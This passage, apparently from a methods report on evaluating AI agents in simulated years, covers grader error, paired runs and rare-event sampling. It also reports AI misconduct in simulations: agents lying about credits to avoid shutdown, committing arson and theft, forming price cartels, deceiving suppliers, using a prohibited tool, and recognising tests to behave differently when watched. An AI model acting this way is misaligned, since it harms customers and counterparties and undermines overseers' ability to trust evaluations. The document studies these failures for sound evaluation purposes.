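Counts of attempts and counts of completed acts can also give opposite impressions. Agents in the Grok town offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Across all five towns, Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. A low count of completed acts may simply mean that the agents were bad at buying votes and bribing others.

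**Lies.** The Claude town had no crimes but the most confirmed lies. Typically an agent announced that it had no credits and would shut down unless someone sent it one, when the town's ledger showed it had some left. A team that measured only crimes would have called this the safest town. The total was high partly because ten agents were talking for 15 days, and the rate of about one confirmed lie a day was close to the Grok town's. Counting a lie told to five agents as five lies also inflates the total. The grader's 29 flags in this town came from roughly six episodes.

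Akkil and colleagues found that models behaved differently when they shared a town with other models. The table shows violations as a share of all actions.

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

They conclude that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of those around it, so testing a model on its own is not enough to certify it as safe. This is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The Claude figure comes from one episode involving one agent, Kade. After a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice. In the all-Claude town, the agent with the same role committed no violations in 1,826 actions, but nobody there burned down houses, so the zero measures how Claude agents behave without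 provocation.

The tenfold drop for Grok has other possible explanations. Grok played all ten roles in its own town but only three in the mixed one, where the conflict mediator ran on Gemini. The Gemini rate in the mixed town comes mostly from two individuals, who committed 216 of the 237 violations. Each town has only one published run, so chance could also explain some of these differences.

Akkil and colleagues present their results as illustrations and make no causal claims about the models. Others have drawn stronger conclusions. *AI Agents Commit Virtual Arson and Self-Deletion in Long-Term Simulation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database labelled as AI-generated, concludes that the experiment "demonstrates real realized harm", although the buildings set on fire existed only in software.

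Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* (2026) is more sceptical, and its full headline includes the question of whether agents would do the same in the real world. It also reports the researchers' explanation that the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The researchers' own logs fit this explanation poorly, because in the Grok town the first punches came within hours and five agents had committed violations by the end of the first day.

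### What a validated score requires

How much evidence a score needs depends on the claim someone wants to make with it, according to Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*. They distinguish claims about a *criterion*, which people can observe directly, from claims about a *construct*, an abstract quality such as reasoning or trustworthiness. The further the claim is from what the team measured, the more evidence it needs. For the insurer, three claims of increasing ambition might be:

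- "The AI made 73 wrongful payments in the simulated year." This is a criterion that the simulation measures directly. The insurer has to show that its grader counts correctly and, if the claim is about claims handling in general, that the scenarios cover the relevant cases (*content validity*).
- "Systems that score better in the simulation make fewer wrongful payments after deployment." The simulation measures one thing and the claim concerns another, so the insurer needs evidence that the first predicts the second (*predictive validity*). GovScore lacks this evidence.
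- "The AI is well governed." This is a construct. The score should agree with other measures of good governance (*convergent validity*) and should not follow things that are different from it (*discriminant validity*).

The measures of crime and lying in the Claude town do not agree, which suggests that "safety" there is at least two things. A simple test of discriminant validity is to run a dummy AI that does nothing for 365 days. If it gets a good governance score, the score partly measures inactivity. A second dummy that pays every claim immediately would show how low the score can go.

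Salaudeen and colleagues add *consequential validity*, which concerns the effects of using a score. If managers reward a team for a low violation count, the team may make the AI send every claim to a human. The count would fall, but customers would wait longer.

Few AI benchmarks offer this kind of support. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented any evidence of construct validity, 31% compared their results with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The review covers publications up to 2024, before most of the year-long simulations existed.

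Bean and colleagues recommend precisely defining the quality being measured, stating what the definition leaves out, scoring its components separately, and controlling for unrelated skills that affect the result. In a simulated year, these skills would include note-taking and staying active. A governance report that followed this advice would show the numbers of claims handled, violations attempted, violations completed and requests escalated side by side, so that readers could easily spot an idle AI.

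### When the grader is wrong

All of these scores depend on the grader being right. In Emergence World, Gemini 2.5 Flash judged all 70,489 logged actions, and Akkil and colleagues compared its 81 flags for deception with the towns' records. They confirmed 39 as lies, found 14 to be wrong and could not check 17. The other 11 belonged to experiments in which agents deliberately spread false claims. Some of the wrong flags were on truthful reports of a theft or a fire. When a request to the grader failed, the software recorded all 50 actions in the batch as clean.

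The errors were also uneven, with none of the 29 flags wrong in the Claude town but four of the eight wrong in the Grok town. Using one grader everywhere therefore did not make the towns comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attack tests for AI, argues more generally that a valid comparison requires each measurement to be valid, and that applying the same procedure to both systems is neither necessary nor sufficient.

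Small error rates do great damage when violations are rare. Suppose the insurer's AI commits a violation in one claim in 1,000, and the grader catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of clean claims:

```
violations:          73,000 × 0.001  =  73
correctly flagged:       73 × 0.90   ≈  66
wrongly flagged:     72,927 × 0.01   ≈ 729
all flags:                           ≈ 795, or 1.09% of claims
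```

The raw rate is about eleven times the true rate, and only one flag in twelve is a real violation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) addresses the same problem in content moderation and shows that when violations are rare, most of the error comes from clean items being wrongly flagged. Here, catching every violation would add only seven flags, while halving the number of clean claims wrongly flagged would remove 365.

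Such a grader can also hide the effect of governance. If a better governance layer halved violations, the total would fall from 795 flags to about 762, a drop of 4%, and the insurer might conclude that the layer had almost no effect.

Real graders can be much worse than this one. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of agents with long-term memory, compared a grader with reference labels on 855 cases. For breaches of confidentiality, the grader made 61 correct flags and 95 wrong ones, and missed one breach. It wrongly flagged 12% of the clean cases. At that rate, it would raise about 8,700 false flags in the insurer's year. Most of the errors came from synthetic data, where the grader mistook ordinary professional work for violations. It made two wrong flags in 186 cases based on emails from the energy company Enron, compared with 58 in 252 cases from a simulated registrar's office.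 A grader that performs well on real records may therefore do badly on a simulated year.

Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in epidemiology in 1978, for imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes it for language-model graders, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it. *Sensitivity* is the share of violations the grader flags, and *specificity* is the share of clean cases it does not flag.

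```
true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)
          = (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.99 − 1)
          = 0.00089 ÷ 0.89
          = 0.001
```

This recovers the right answer because the example gives the exact error rates. In practice, the insurer has to estimate them by having experts check a sample of claims. In 1,000 random claims, the experts can expect to find one violation, which is far too few to estimate sensitivity. They can also expect about ten false flags, which is compatible with a false-flag rate anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. At 0.5%, the formula gives 480 violations for the year. At 1.1% or more, it gives a negative number, which the insurer would have to report as zero.

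For rare violations, a better method is to have people read all 795 flags, which removes the false ones and leaves 66. To estimate how many the grader missed, the insurer can plant 200 known violations in copies of the log. If the grader catches 180, its sensitivity is probably between 85% and 94%, which puts the true total at roughly 70 to 78. This estimate works only if the planted violations are as hard to spot as the AI's own.

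The correction is even less stable with a weak grader. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 70%, the formula divides by 0.3, so any error in the numerator more than triples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies a further risk in measuring the grader's errors on one system and using them to correct the results of another. This risk applies when the insurer compares its AI with and without the governance layer. The layer adds refusals and escalations to the log, and the grader may mistake a blocked payment for a completed one, so each version needs its own human-checked sample.

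A pass mark needs the same adjustment. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) converts a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the rate that an imperfect grader reports. If the insurer tolerates violations in 0.2% of claims, the grader can flag up to 1% + (90% − 1%) × 0.2%, or about 1.18%, of claims. That is 860 flags, so a year with 795 would pass. Comparing the 795 flags directly with the limit of 146 violations would wrongly fail the AI.

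The simplest remedy is to give the grader less to judge. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their assigned limits under pressure to reach a goal, counts the violations that a program can verify and uses a language-model judge only for the rest. Its main results are the program's count, which serves as a minimum, and the total from both methods. It reports the corrected figure only as a check, because the judge flags too much and the correction relies on a small pilot audit. In the insurer's case, code can verify whether a payment exceeded £1,000 without approval, or whether the policy was in force on the day of the damage. The language model would judge only questions that need interpretation, such as whether the AI's stated reason for a payment matches the customer's letter.

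## Cause and chance in year-long runs

Suppose the insurer's AI makes 73 wrongful payments in a simulated year without the governance layer and 55 with it, and the grader has counted correctly. The layer may have prevented 18 wrongful payments. But something else may have differed between the two runs, or two runs of the same system may often differ by 18 wrongful payments.

### Switching the layer on and off

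To isolate the layer's effect, a team runs the same model with and without it, keeping the instructions, memory, tools and seeds the same. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison of this kind with AI models playing two competing firms. The firms sell the same two products and decide each round how much of each to produce. They can avoid competing by quietly dividing the market, so that each dominates one product.

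The experiment had three versions with 90 runs each. In one, the firms had no governance. In another, their instructions contained a written ban on collusion. In the third, a program monitored their output and issued warnings, fines and suspensions. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without governance and 5.6% of those with enforcement, while the written ban made no reliable difference.

Including the written ban was a good decision, because it shows that telling the models the rule was not enough. But it doesn't fully separate the effects of the parts of the enforced version, which also sent the firms a notice each round about their status and possible penalties. The program also looked for the same signs of market division that the researchers used to score the outcome, so firms had a direct incentive to score well and might have found other ways to collude.

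The insurer could add a version in *shadow mode*, where the layer records its verdicts but doesn't enforce them. If the AI attempts 100 violations in shadow mode and 60 when the layer is enforcing, the layer is changing the AI's behaviour as well as blocking its actions. If attempts rise instead, the AI may be retrying what the layer blocked.

### Removing one component at a time

*VeriWeave Govern* tests which parts of the layer matter by removing each of six controls in turn. With all six in place, the software wrongly allowed none of the 60,000 artificial cases.

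| Control removed | Cases wrongly allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Check on supporting evidence | 28.7% | 57.2% |
| Rule that a ban overrides a permission | 21.2% | 0% |
| Human review of unknown actions | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| Human review of high-impact actions | 8.9% | 0% |
| Use of the policy version in force at the time | 6.7% | 0% |
| Check for contradictory evidence | 0.1% | 0.7% |

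A team that measured only attacks would have concluded that three of these controls do nothing. The check for contradictory evidence contributed little on either measure, but it may still be useful if another control catches the same cases. Removing either control alone would then change nothing, so a team should also try removing overlapping controls in pairs.

The cases in that test were fixed, whereas an AI in a simulated year reacts to the change. The insurer's AI splits large payments to stay under the £1,000 limit. If the insurer removed the permission check, the AI would have no reason to split payments, so the monitor that looks for split payments would seem unnecessary. Removing the audit record would probably change nothing during the run, because its value comes from people reading it later.

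Testing the insurer's four-part layer this way requires six versions: the full layer, no layer, and four versions each missing a different part. Running each version five times would cost $180,000 to $390,000, based on the earlier estimate of $6,000 to $13,000 per run for GPT-6 Sol.

### What spoils the comparison

The AI usually runs on its provider's computers, and the provider may change it between runs or during one. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Claude Fable 5 flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry and not in the answer, so the evaluators had to score the tasks without a switch separately. The insurer should record which model answered each call. It should also alternate runs with and without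 the layer, so that an unannounced update affects both sets of runs about equally.

Comparing runs fairly requires keeping the model's settings fixed as well as the model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens on its "Max" setting as on "High". Its history therefore filled up sooner on "Max", and the software had to compress it more than twice as often. The model earned much more on "High" than on "Max".

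A governance layer could cause a milder form of this problem. Every refusal and request for approval takes up space in the AI's context window, so a layer that sends many messages might make the AI forget older matters sooner. To check, the insurer could run a placebo layer that sends messages of similar length but approves everything.

Tuning rules on the test can make them look better than they are. Suppose the insurer tries ten equally good wordings of its rules. Each would average 55 wrongful payments a year, but individual runs typically vary by about 10 either way. If the insurer runs each wording once, the best of the ten will have about 40 wrongful payments on average. The apparent improvement of 15 is luck and will vanish when the insurer repeats the test with new seeds.

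Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tried several sets of fines and other settings, picked one, and locked it with a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change. All their reported results come from runs made after that. This sensible precaution keeps any lucky runs that influenced the choice of settings out of the results, but the settings could still suit that particular market better than others.

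A mistake in the first weeks can determine the rest of the year. In the original Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs, but in its worst run it sold nothing and ended with $476. Backlund and Petersson report that its shortest run went wrong when the model thought an order had arrived before it had. The model gave up after about 18 simulated days. If a run with the governance layer happened to fail this way, readers might blame the layer for the lost sales and also credit it with a year without violations.

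Shared seeds don't prevent this, because they give each run the same customers and deliveries, but the AI can still make different mistakes. One remedy is to save the complete state of a run on day 60, including the AI's notes, and continue it several times with the layer and several times without, so that all the continuations share the same first two months. The result applies only to that history, so the insurer should repeat this from several different starting points.

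### Keeping paired runs paired

Pairing runs by seed is worth the effort because it can greatly reduce the effect of luck. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the standard formula:

```
variance of the average difference =
    (variance with the layer + variance without it − 2 × covariance)
    ÷ number of pairs
```

The variance measures how much results spread out, and the covariance measures how much the two versions' results rise and fall together. Suppose each version's yearly total has a standard deviation of 10 wrongful payments. With five unpaired runs of each version, the difference between their averages has a standard error of 6.3 payments. Pairing the runs lowers the standard error to 2.8 if the paired totals have a correlation of 0.8. The insurer would need 25 unpaired runs of each version to get the same precision.

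The benefit depends on each event getting the same random draw in both runs. A single stream of random numbers goes out of step between the runs as soon as the layer blocks something. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), a paper on disease models, the outcomes then quickly lose their covariance. Separate streams for separate parts of the world help, but Buffalo and colleagues point out that events within one stream can still go out of step. If the layer leads to one extra delivery, every later delivery gets a different delay.

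Their solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and the name of the event:

```
luck = function(seed, "claim 8114: days until the plumber reports")
```

The plumber's report on claim 8114 then takes the same time in both runs, whatever happened before it. Events that occur in only one run get their own random numbers, so they don't change the numbers used for other events.

Designers must still decide what counts as the same event across simulations. Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a patient who meets one healthcare worker in the first simulation and a different one in the second. The patient's luck could be tied to the appointment or to that particular pair of people. The insurer has the same choice when a backlog sends a claim to a different simulated handler. If handlers differ only in ways the simulation represents, such as strictness, it makes sense to tie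 the luck to the claim.

Buffalo and colleagues also suggest a placebo test for the pairing. An intervention that changes nothing should leave the outcome identical, and any difference reveals a fault in the random numbers. When the simulation includes a language model, some difference is likely even without such a fault, because the model may answer the same message differently each time. The insurer can measure this difference by running the same version twice with the same seed. If two identical runs typically end 14 payments apart, a gap of 18 between the versions with and without the layer is weak evidence that the layer had an effect.

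### When the world's own rules matter

A clean comparison shows what the layer does in only one simulated world. *Artificial Institutions* (Chupilkin, 2026) shows how much a world's background rules can matter. In its experiment, four AI buyers and four AI sellers traded under five sets of market rules. Their private values, costs and payoff instructions stayed the same, and the best possible result was always three trades with a total gain of $120. The table shows the share of that gain the agents achieved.

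| Rules of the market | All | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A program matches sealed bids and offers | 88.6% | 92.3% | 98.2% | 63.8% | 100.0% |
| Traders arrive one at a time and accept, post or pass | 71.5% | 80.4% | 89.1% | 81.4% | 35.2% |
| Sellers post prices | 66.5% | 68.2% | 74.8% | 54.8% | 68.2% |
| Buyers post prices | 66.2% | 68.0% | 85.8% | 51.1% | 59.8% |
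| Random pairs each make one proposal | 56.4% | 54.4% | 57.1% | 33.2% | 81.0% |

Gemini was the best model under two sets of market rules and by far the worst under another. Someone who had tested only one set would have reached a confident but misleading conclusion about Gemini.

Part of the difference between markets comes directly from how they pair traders. A program that matches the highest bids with the lowest offers makes deals easier to reach, whereas random pairing can put together two traders who have no price both would accept. The experiment was also small, with ten markets of five rounds for each combination of model and rules, and it didn't test a governance layer.

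Still, a simulated year contains many such rules, including whether customers write before or after the AI sets its prices, how long a supervisor takes to reply, and whether two agents can see each other's messages. If the layer halves wrongful payments when supervisors reply the next day, the insurer should find out whether it still does when they take a week. A governance layer can also change these rules. When it delays large payments by a day, the AI may have more information when it acts, and the delay could prevent more mistakes than the human approval does.

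### Why 365 days are not 365 observations

A simulated year produces 365 daily results, and it is tempting to treat them as 365 separate pieces of evidence. But Tuesday resembles Monday, because the AI has the same notes, the same backlog and mostly the same suppliers. If the similarity fades steadily from day to day, the following formula gives the approximate number of independent days that would tell us as much about the average:

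```
effective days = days × (1 − r) ÷ (1 + r)
               = 365 × (1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 + 0.9)
               ≈ 19
```

Here *r* is the correlation between one day and the next. When *r* is 0.5, the year is equivalent to about 122 independent days, and when *r* is 0.9, to only about 19.

Suppose the AI escalates 10% of claims on an average day, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Treating the days as independent gives a 95% margin of error of 0.4 points either way for the yearly average. If the correlation between one day's rate and the next is 0.9, the correct margin is about 1.8 points.

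Even the corrected margin can be too narrow, because it covers only the variation within the run. For example, the AI might misread a rule in January in half of all runs and then make ten wrongful payments a month, but make only two a month in the other half. A single run of either kind would look stable, and no one could tell from its daily figures that the other kind exists. Emergence World has this limitation, with one published run per town.

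The same problem affects individual claims, because claims within a run share the AI's notes and habits. Five runs contain 365,000 claims, but if just 0.1% of the variation between claims comes from differences between runs, they estimate the average only about as precisely as 5,000 independent claims would.

The number of runs usually matters most for conclusions about a system, but even runs may be the wrong unit for conclusions about AI models in general. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues had 90 runs of each version but only six pairings of models, such as Gemini with Grok, so they also ran a test that counts each pairing once. With six pairings, the lowest p-value such a test can give is 0.03, even if the layer helps in all six.

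### What zero violations can show

How much reassurance a year without violations provides depends on what the insurer counts. If each case independently has a probability *p* of a violation, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. For large *n*, this limit is about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

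| Observation | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|
| 73,000 clean claims | A violation in 1 of every 24,000 claims |
| 1 clean year | 3 violations a year |
| 5 clean runs | A 45% chance that a run contains a violation |
| 59 clean runs | Just under a 5% chance that a run contains a violation |

The first two rows describe the same evidence, since one violation per 24,000 claims is about three violations in a year of 73,000 claims. Quoting only the first row makes the result sound far more impressive. The second row also assumes that violations occur independently and at a constant rate, which is often untrue of a real year.

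The limit for claims can be far too low when violations come in clusters. Suppose that in 30% of runs the AI writes down a wrong rule and then makes 300 wrongful payments, while the other runs have none. The average is 90 wrongful payments a year. But a single run has a 70% chance of being clean, and from a clean run the insurer would calculate an upper limit of three. Five runs would all be clean about 17% of the time. Counting whole runs avoids this false precision, because five clean runs give an upper limit of 45% on the chance that a run fails, which is above the true 30%.

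Reaching 59 clean runs is expensive. At the prices in Andon Labs' September 2026 report, 59 simulated years of Vending-Bench 2 would cost about $6,100 with GPT-6 Sol and $48,000 with GPT-6 Astra. The insurer's much busier year would cost $350,000 to $770,000 even with GPT-6 Sol. One run with a violation would raise the required number of runs to 93.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation made the classic calculation of this kind for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American roads had about 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving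 alone. Simulated miles are much cheaper, but the resulting limit on the death rate applies to simulated roads.

### Nine cartels against four

In most comparisons, both sides fail in some runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs (75%) of the company's internal business simulations, compared with 4 of 12 (33%) for Claude Opus 4.8, which looks like a large difference.

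Fisher's exact test is a standard test for samples this small. Cartels formed in 13 of the 24 runs. If the two models were equally prone to forming them, chance alone would divide the 13 at least this unevenly, in either direction, about 10% of the time. This two-sided p-value of 0.10 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. A chi-squared test, which uses an approximation, gives 0.04. Because the result is significant under one test but not the other, the evidence suggests a difference but doesn't establish one. If the true rates are 75% and 33%, Andon Labs would need about 26 runs of each model for an 80% chance of a significant result with Fisher's test.

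Five games of Vending-Bench Arena, where several models run vending machines at the same location, provide some further evidence for a difference. Fable 5 was the only model that started a cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to join, and GPT-5.5 never did. Andon Labs acknowledges that five games is a small sample.

The cause of the difference is also unclear. Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more opportunities to collude. This explains only part of the gap, because the share of its emails that concerned coordination was also more than twice as high as Opus 4.8's. A company that wants to know how often its AI will form a cartel in a year needs the rate per run, whatever the cause. Someone studying the model's attitude to collusion would also want the rate per email.

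For a later pair of models, by contrast, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but its cause is less clear. Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in none of its four. If the models were equally inclined to collude, chance would produce a split this complete only about once in 210 times. But a cartel needs partners, and Opus 5 played against GPT and Kimi models, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, while Opus 5.5 faced GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7. The model itself probably did change, because Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. To measure how much, Andon Labs would have to test both models against the same opponents.

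### Making rare failures less rare

If a failure occurs in one run in 1,000, there is a 74% chance that it won't occur in any of 300 ordinary runs. *Rare-event sampling* methods make such failures more common in the simulation, then correct the estimated failure rate to account for the increase.

**Importance sampling** makes the triggers more frequent. The reweighting of hard claims described earlier is a simple case: the generator produces ten times too many, and each counts for a tenth. Over a year-long run, however, an early trigger affects everything after it, so the correction has to apply to the whole run. The program multiplies together a weight for every random draw whose probability it changed:

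```
weight of a run = product, over all changed draws, of
    normal probability of what happened ÷ changed probability of what happened
```

These weights quickly become very uneven. Suppose a supplier has a 1% chance of failing on any given day, and the insurer's designers raise it to 2%. A hundred weighted runs then estimate a yearly average about as precisely as 16 ordinary ones. If the designers raise it to 10%, a handful of runs with unusually few failures get nearly all the weight, and the estimate is useless. The method works best when designers change the odds of only a few draws, such as whether one organised fraudster appears during the year.

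**Splitting** concentrates on runs that have already moved towards a failure, without changing the probabilities. Suppose a serious fraud requires three steps: the AI writes down a wrong rule, it later applies that rule to a large claim, and the monitor misses the payment. If each step has a 10% chance once the previous one has happened, the fraud occurs in one run in 1,000.

The insurer starts 100 runs and saves the state of the ten or so in which the AI writes down the wrong rule. It starts 100 continuations from those saved states, saves the ten or so that reach the second step, and starts 100 more from there. About ten of the last 100 end in fraud. Multiplying the three rates gives an estimated fraud rate of 10% × 10% × 10%, or one in 1,000. The estimate takes 300 runs, most of which cover only part of the year.

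The estimate is still rough. Even if all the continuations were independent, it would be compatible with anything from about one in 360 to one in 2,800. They are not fully independent, because all those in the second round descend from about ten histories. If one of those histories is unusually bad, its descendants will be too.

Splitting also requires the designers to know the steps in advance. A fraud that succeeds without a wrong rule in the notes would never be counted, so the estimate would be too low. The saved state must also include the world, the queue of delayed events, the AI's context and notes, and the governance layer's records, such as how much it has already approved that day. The AI must be free to act differently in each continuation. If its answers and the events that follow are the same every time, 100 continuations provide no more information than one.

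## AI systems that recognise the simulation

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is being tested or is in a simulation. It mainly threatens external validity, because the AI may be acting on a belief that it would not hold in deployment. More runs, shared seeds and rare-event sampling measure behaviour in the simulated year more precisely, but they don't correct for an AI that behaves differently because it has noticed the year is simulated.

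### How researchers detect it

One way to measure whether a model recognises a simulation is to give it a mixture of real and simulated logs and ask how likely each one is to be a test. The usual score is the chance that a randomly chosen simulated log gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen real one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect. OpenAI has measured detection rates for replayed conversations and for traditional tests. The insurer could cut its logs off at day 3, day 30 and day 200 to find out when its AI can tell that they are simulated, then reword the letters or change the timestamps to find out which clues the AI relies on. However, an AI that can spot a simulation when asked may not consider whether it is in one while it is settling a claim.

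Another method is to read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and count remarks such as "this looks like a test". Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 (the document on abilities and safety tests published with the model) reports significantly more of these remarks than in earlier models. Claude Opus 5 made fewer than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 or Mythos 5, according to its *System Card* (2026), and Anthropic doesn't know why.

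Fewer remarks do not necessarily mean less awareness. Anthropic had already found that awareness in Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized", and when it analysed Opus 5's internal activity, it found cases where the model was aware of a grader without mentioning it. In one session, Opus 5 fetched a web page with a tool its instructions prohibited. Software that translates the model's internal activity into text suggested that Opus 5 was considering how a grader would see this, although the session was not part of its training. Such translations can be wrong, but if this one was right, models can also mistake ordinary work for a test.

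The third method changes the internal activity itself. Researchers can record it on test-like and ordinary text, take the average difference as the "direction" that represents being tested, and subtract that direction while the model works:

```
adjusted activity = activity − strength × direction for "this is a test"
```

If misbehaviour increases when researchers subtract the direction that represents awareness of the simulation from a model's activations, that awareness was probably holding it back. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), quotes Anthropic's finding that this kind of intervention modestly increased some forms of misbehaviour in that model. Under such interventions, deception rose more sharply in Opus 4.7 than in any earlier generation. Subtracting a direction may also disturb something else, such as general caution, so researchers should compare the result with the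 effect of subtracting a random direction of the same size.

### What gives a simulated year away

A simulated year gives an AI many clues that it is in a simulation. The clock may jump from one payday to the next. Letters written from a template repeat the same phrases. The AI's tools can solve every problem, and nobody ever writes to the wrong address. In Vending-Bench 2, the model searches the real internet for suppliers and could find dates there that conflict with the simulated calendar. Andon Labs also tells the model at the start that its performance will be evaluated after one year.

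A long run gives the AI more chances to notice that it is in a simulation. If it has a 1% chance of noticing each day, it will have done so by day 69 in half of all runs, and by day 365 in 97% of them. If it then writes "this is a simulation" in its notes, it may read that sentence every day for the rest of the year. If its behaviour changes as a result, the team could mistake the change for drift.

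### Why the bias can go either way

An AI that recognises a test may behave better because it expects someone to check its work, or worse because it thinks nobody real can get hurt. Suppose the insurer's AI would make 73 wrongful payments in a real year (0.1% of claims) and recognises 80% of simulated claims as simulated.

| Effect of recognising a simulated claim | Violation rate on recognised claims | Violations in the simulated year |
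|---|---|---|
| The AI is more careful | 0.02% | 26 |
| No effect | 0.1% | 73 |
| The AI is less careful | 0.3% | 190 |

An AI that is more careful with some claims and less careful with others could even end up near 73.

Comparing runs with and without the governance layer doesn't necessarily remove the bias. If the AI takes the layer's refusals as a sign that it is in a test, and becomes more careful, the layer will look more effective than it is. Care that comes from knowing about the layer is a genuine effect and should carry over to deployment, where the layer will also check payments, but care that comes from expecting a researcher to read the log will not.

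### When nothing after day 365 counts

An announced end date changes an AI's incentives even if it believes its world is real. Suppose a customer in Vending-Bench 2 asks for a $3 refund and, if refunded, would keep bringing in 5 cents of profit a day. The refund earns back its cost only if at least 60 days remain, so an AI that cared only about its final bank balance would stop paying such refunds after day 305. If the simulation has no returning customers, refunds never earn back their cost.

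Models can plan for the end of a run. Andon Labs found that Claude Opus 4.8 kept notes with names such as "endgame_plan", and Qwen3.7-Max stopped restocking its MerchantBench shop when it wrongly thought that the year was about to finish. Not restocking is reasonable when nobody will have time to buy the goods. A rise in violations during the last weeks would be more worrying. A yearly total would not show that rise, so a team should report the final month separately.

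The end date also cuts off delayed consequences. In the insurer's example, a plumber's report arrived 55 days after the claim. If every report took that long, those for claims made in the last 55 days, or 15% of the year, would never arrive, and a score based on reports and complaints would miss any mistakes in handling those claims. The simplest remedy is to keep the end date from the AI, continue the simulation to day 420 and score only the first 365 days, which costs about 15% more. The insurer could instead end each run at random, with the same chance every day, but if runs lasted a year on average, 8% of them would end within the first 30 days.

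### The Vending-Bench record

Andon Labs has documented the conduct of several Claude models in two settings. In Vending-Bench 2, a model runs a business without competitors, so it can mistreat only suppliers and customers. In Vending-Bench Arena, it can also deceive competitors or collude with them.

Andon Labs found that three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, formed price cartels and lied about having paid refunds. Opus 4.6 also lied to suppliers. In the Arena, Futurism reported, it formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3. It also directed competitors to expensive suppliers and denied this several simulated months later. Claude World, a website about Claude, reports that the model was aware of the simulation and that Andon Labs was therefore not particularly concerned. Anthropic's own tests had found Opus 4.6 well aligned, with about as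 little misaligned behaviour overall as its predecessor.

Opus 4.8 behaved better in May. Andon Labs found no deception and less price-fixing, but the model's motive appeared to be fear of penalties. In one case it wondered whether collusion was "something I'd get reported for", decided that the simulation's rules allowed price coordination, and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. Another time it declined to collude because it was risky and "probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had given ethical reasons for refusing. An AI that behaves well because it fears penalties may misbehave wherever the governance layer has a gap. Opus 4.8 was also a poor negotiator, paying about twice as much as Opus 4.7, so it may have told suppliers fewer lies partly because it bargained less.

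Fable 5 was a partial step back in June, according to Andon Labs. It falsely told a supplier that a competitor had quoted a lower price. It called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later in the same run considered proposing it as "market stabilization". It also reasoned that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway".

Yet Fable 5 refused to commit insurance fraud, even when Andon Labs tried to induce it. Andon Labs suggests that the model's limits might depend on how easy the misconduct is to detect rather than how much harm it would do, but warns against reading too much into one test. The model may instead have refused because fraud is hard to describe as anything else, whereas a price agreement can pass as ordinary business.

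In July, Opus 5 played in the Arena against GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the models could email one another under human names and complain to a "management" that always gave the same noncommittal reply and never intervened. All three bought drinks for $1.50. Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then immediately charged $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus 5 matched the lower price, Sol asked the management to fine or disqualify it.

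Vending Times (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. These counts are hard to interpret because a model that makes more agreements has more to break, and breaking an agreement to keep prices high is good for customers. Forming the cartel did more harm than leaving it. Nobody enforced any rules in this round, so it also doesn't show what the models would do under a working governance layer.

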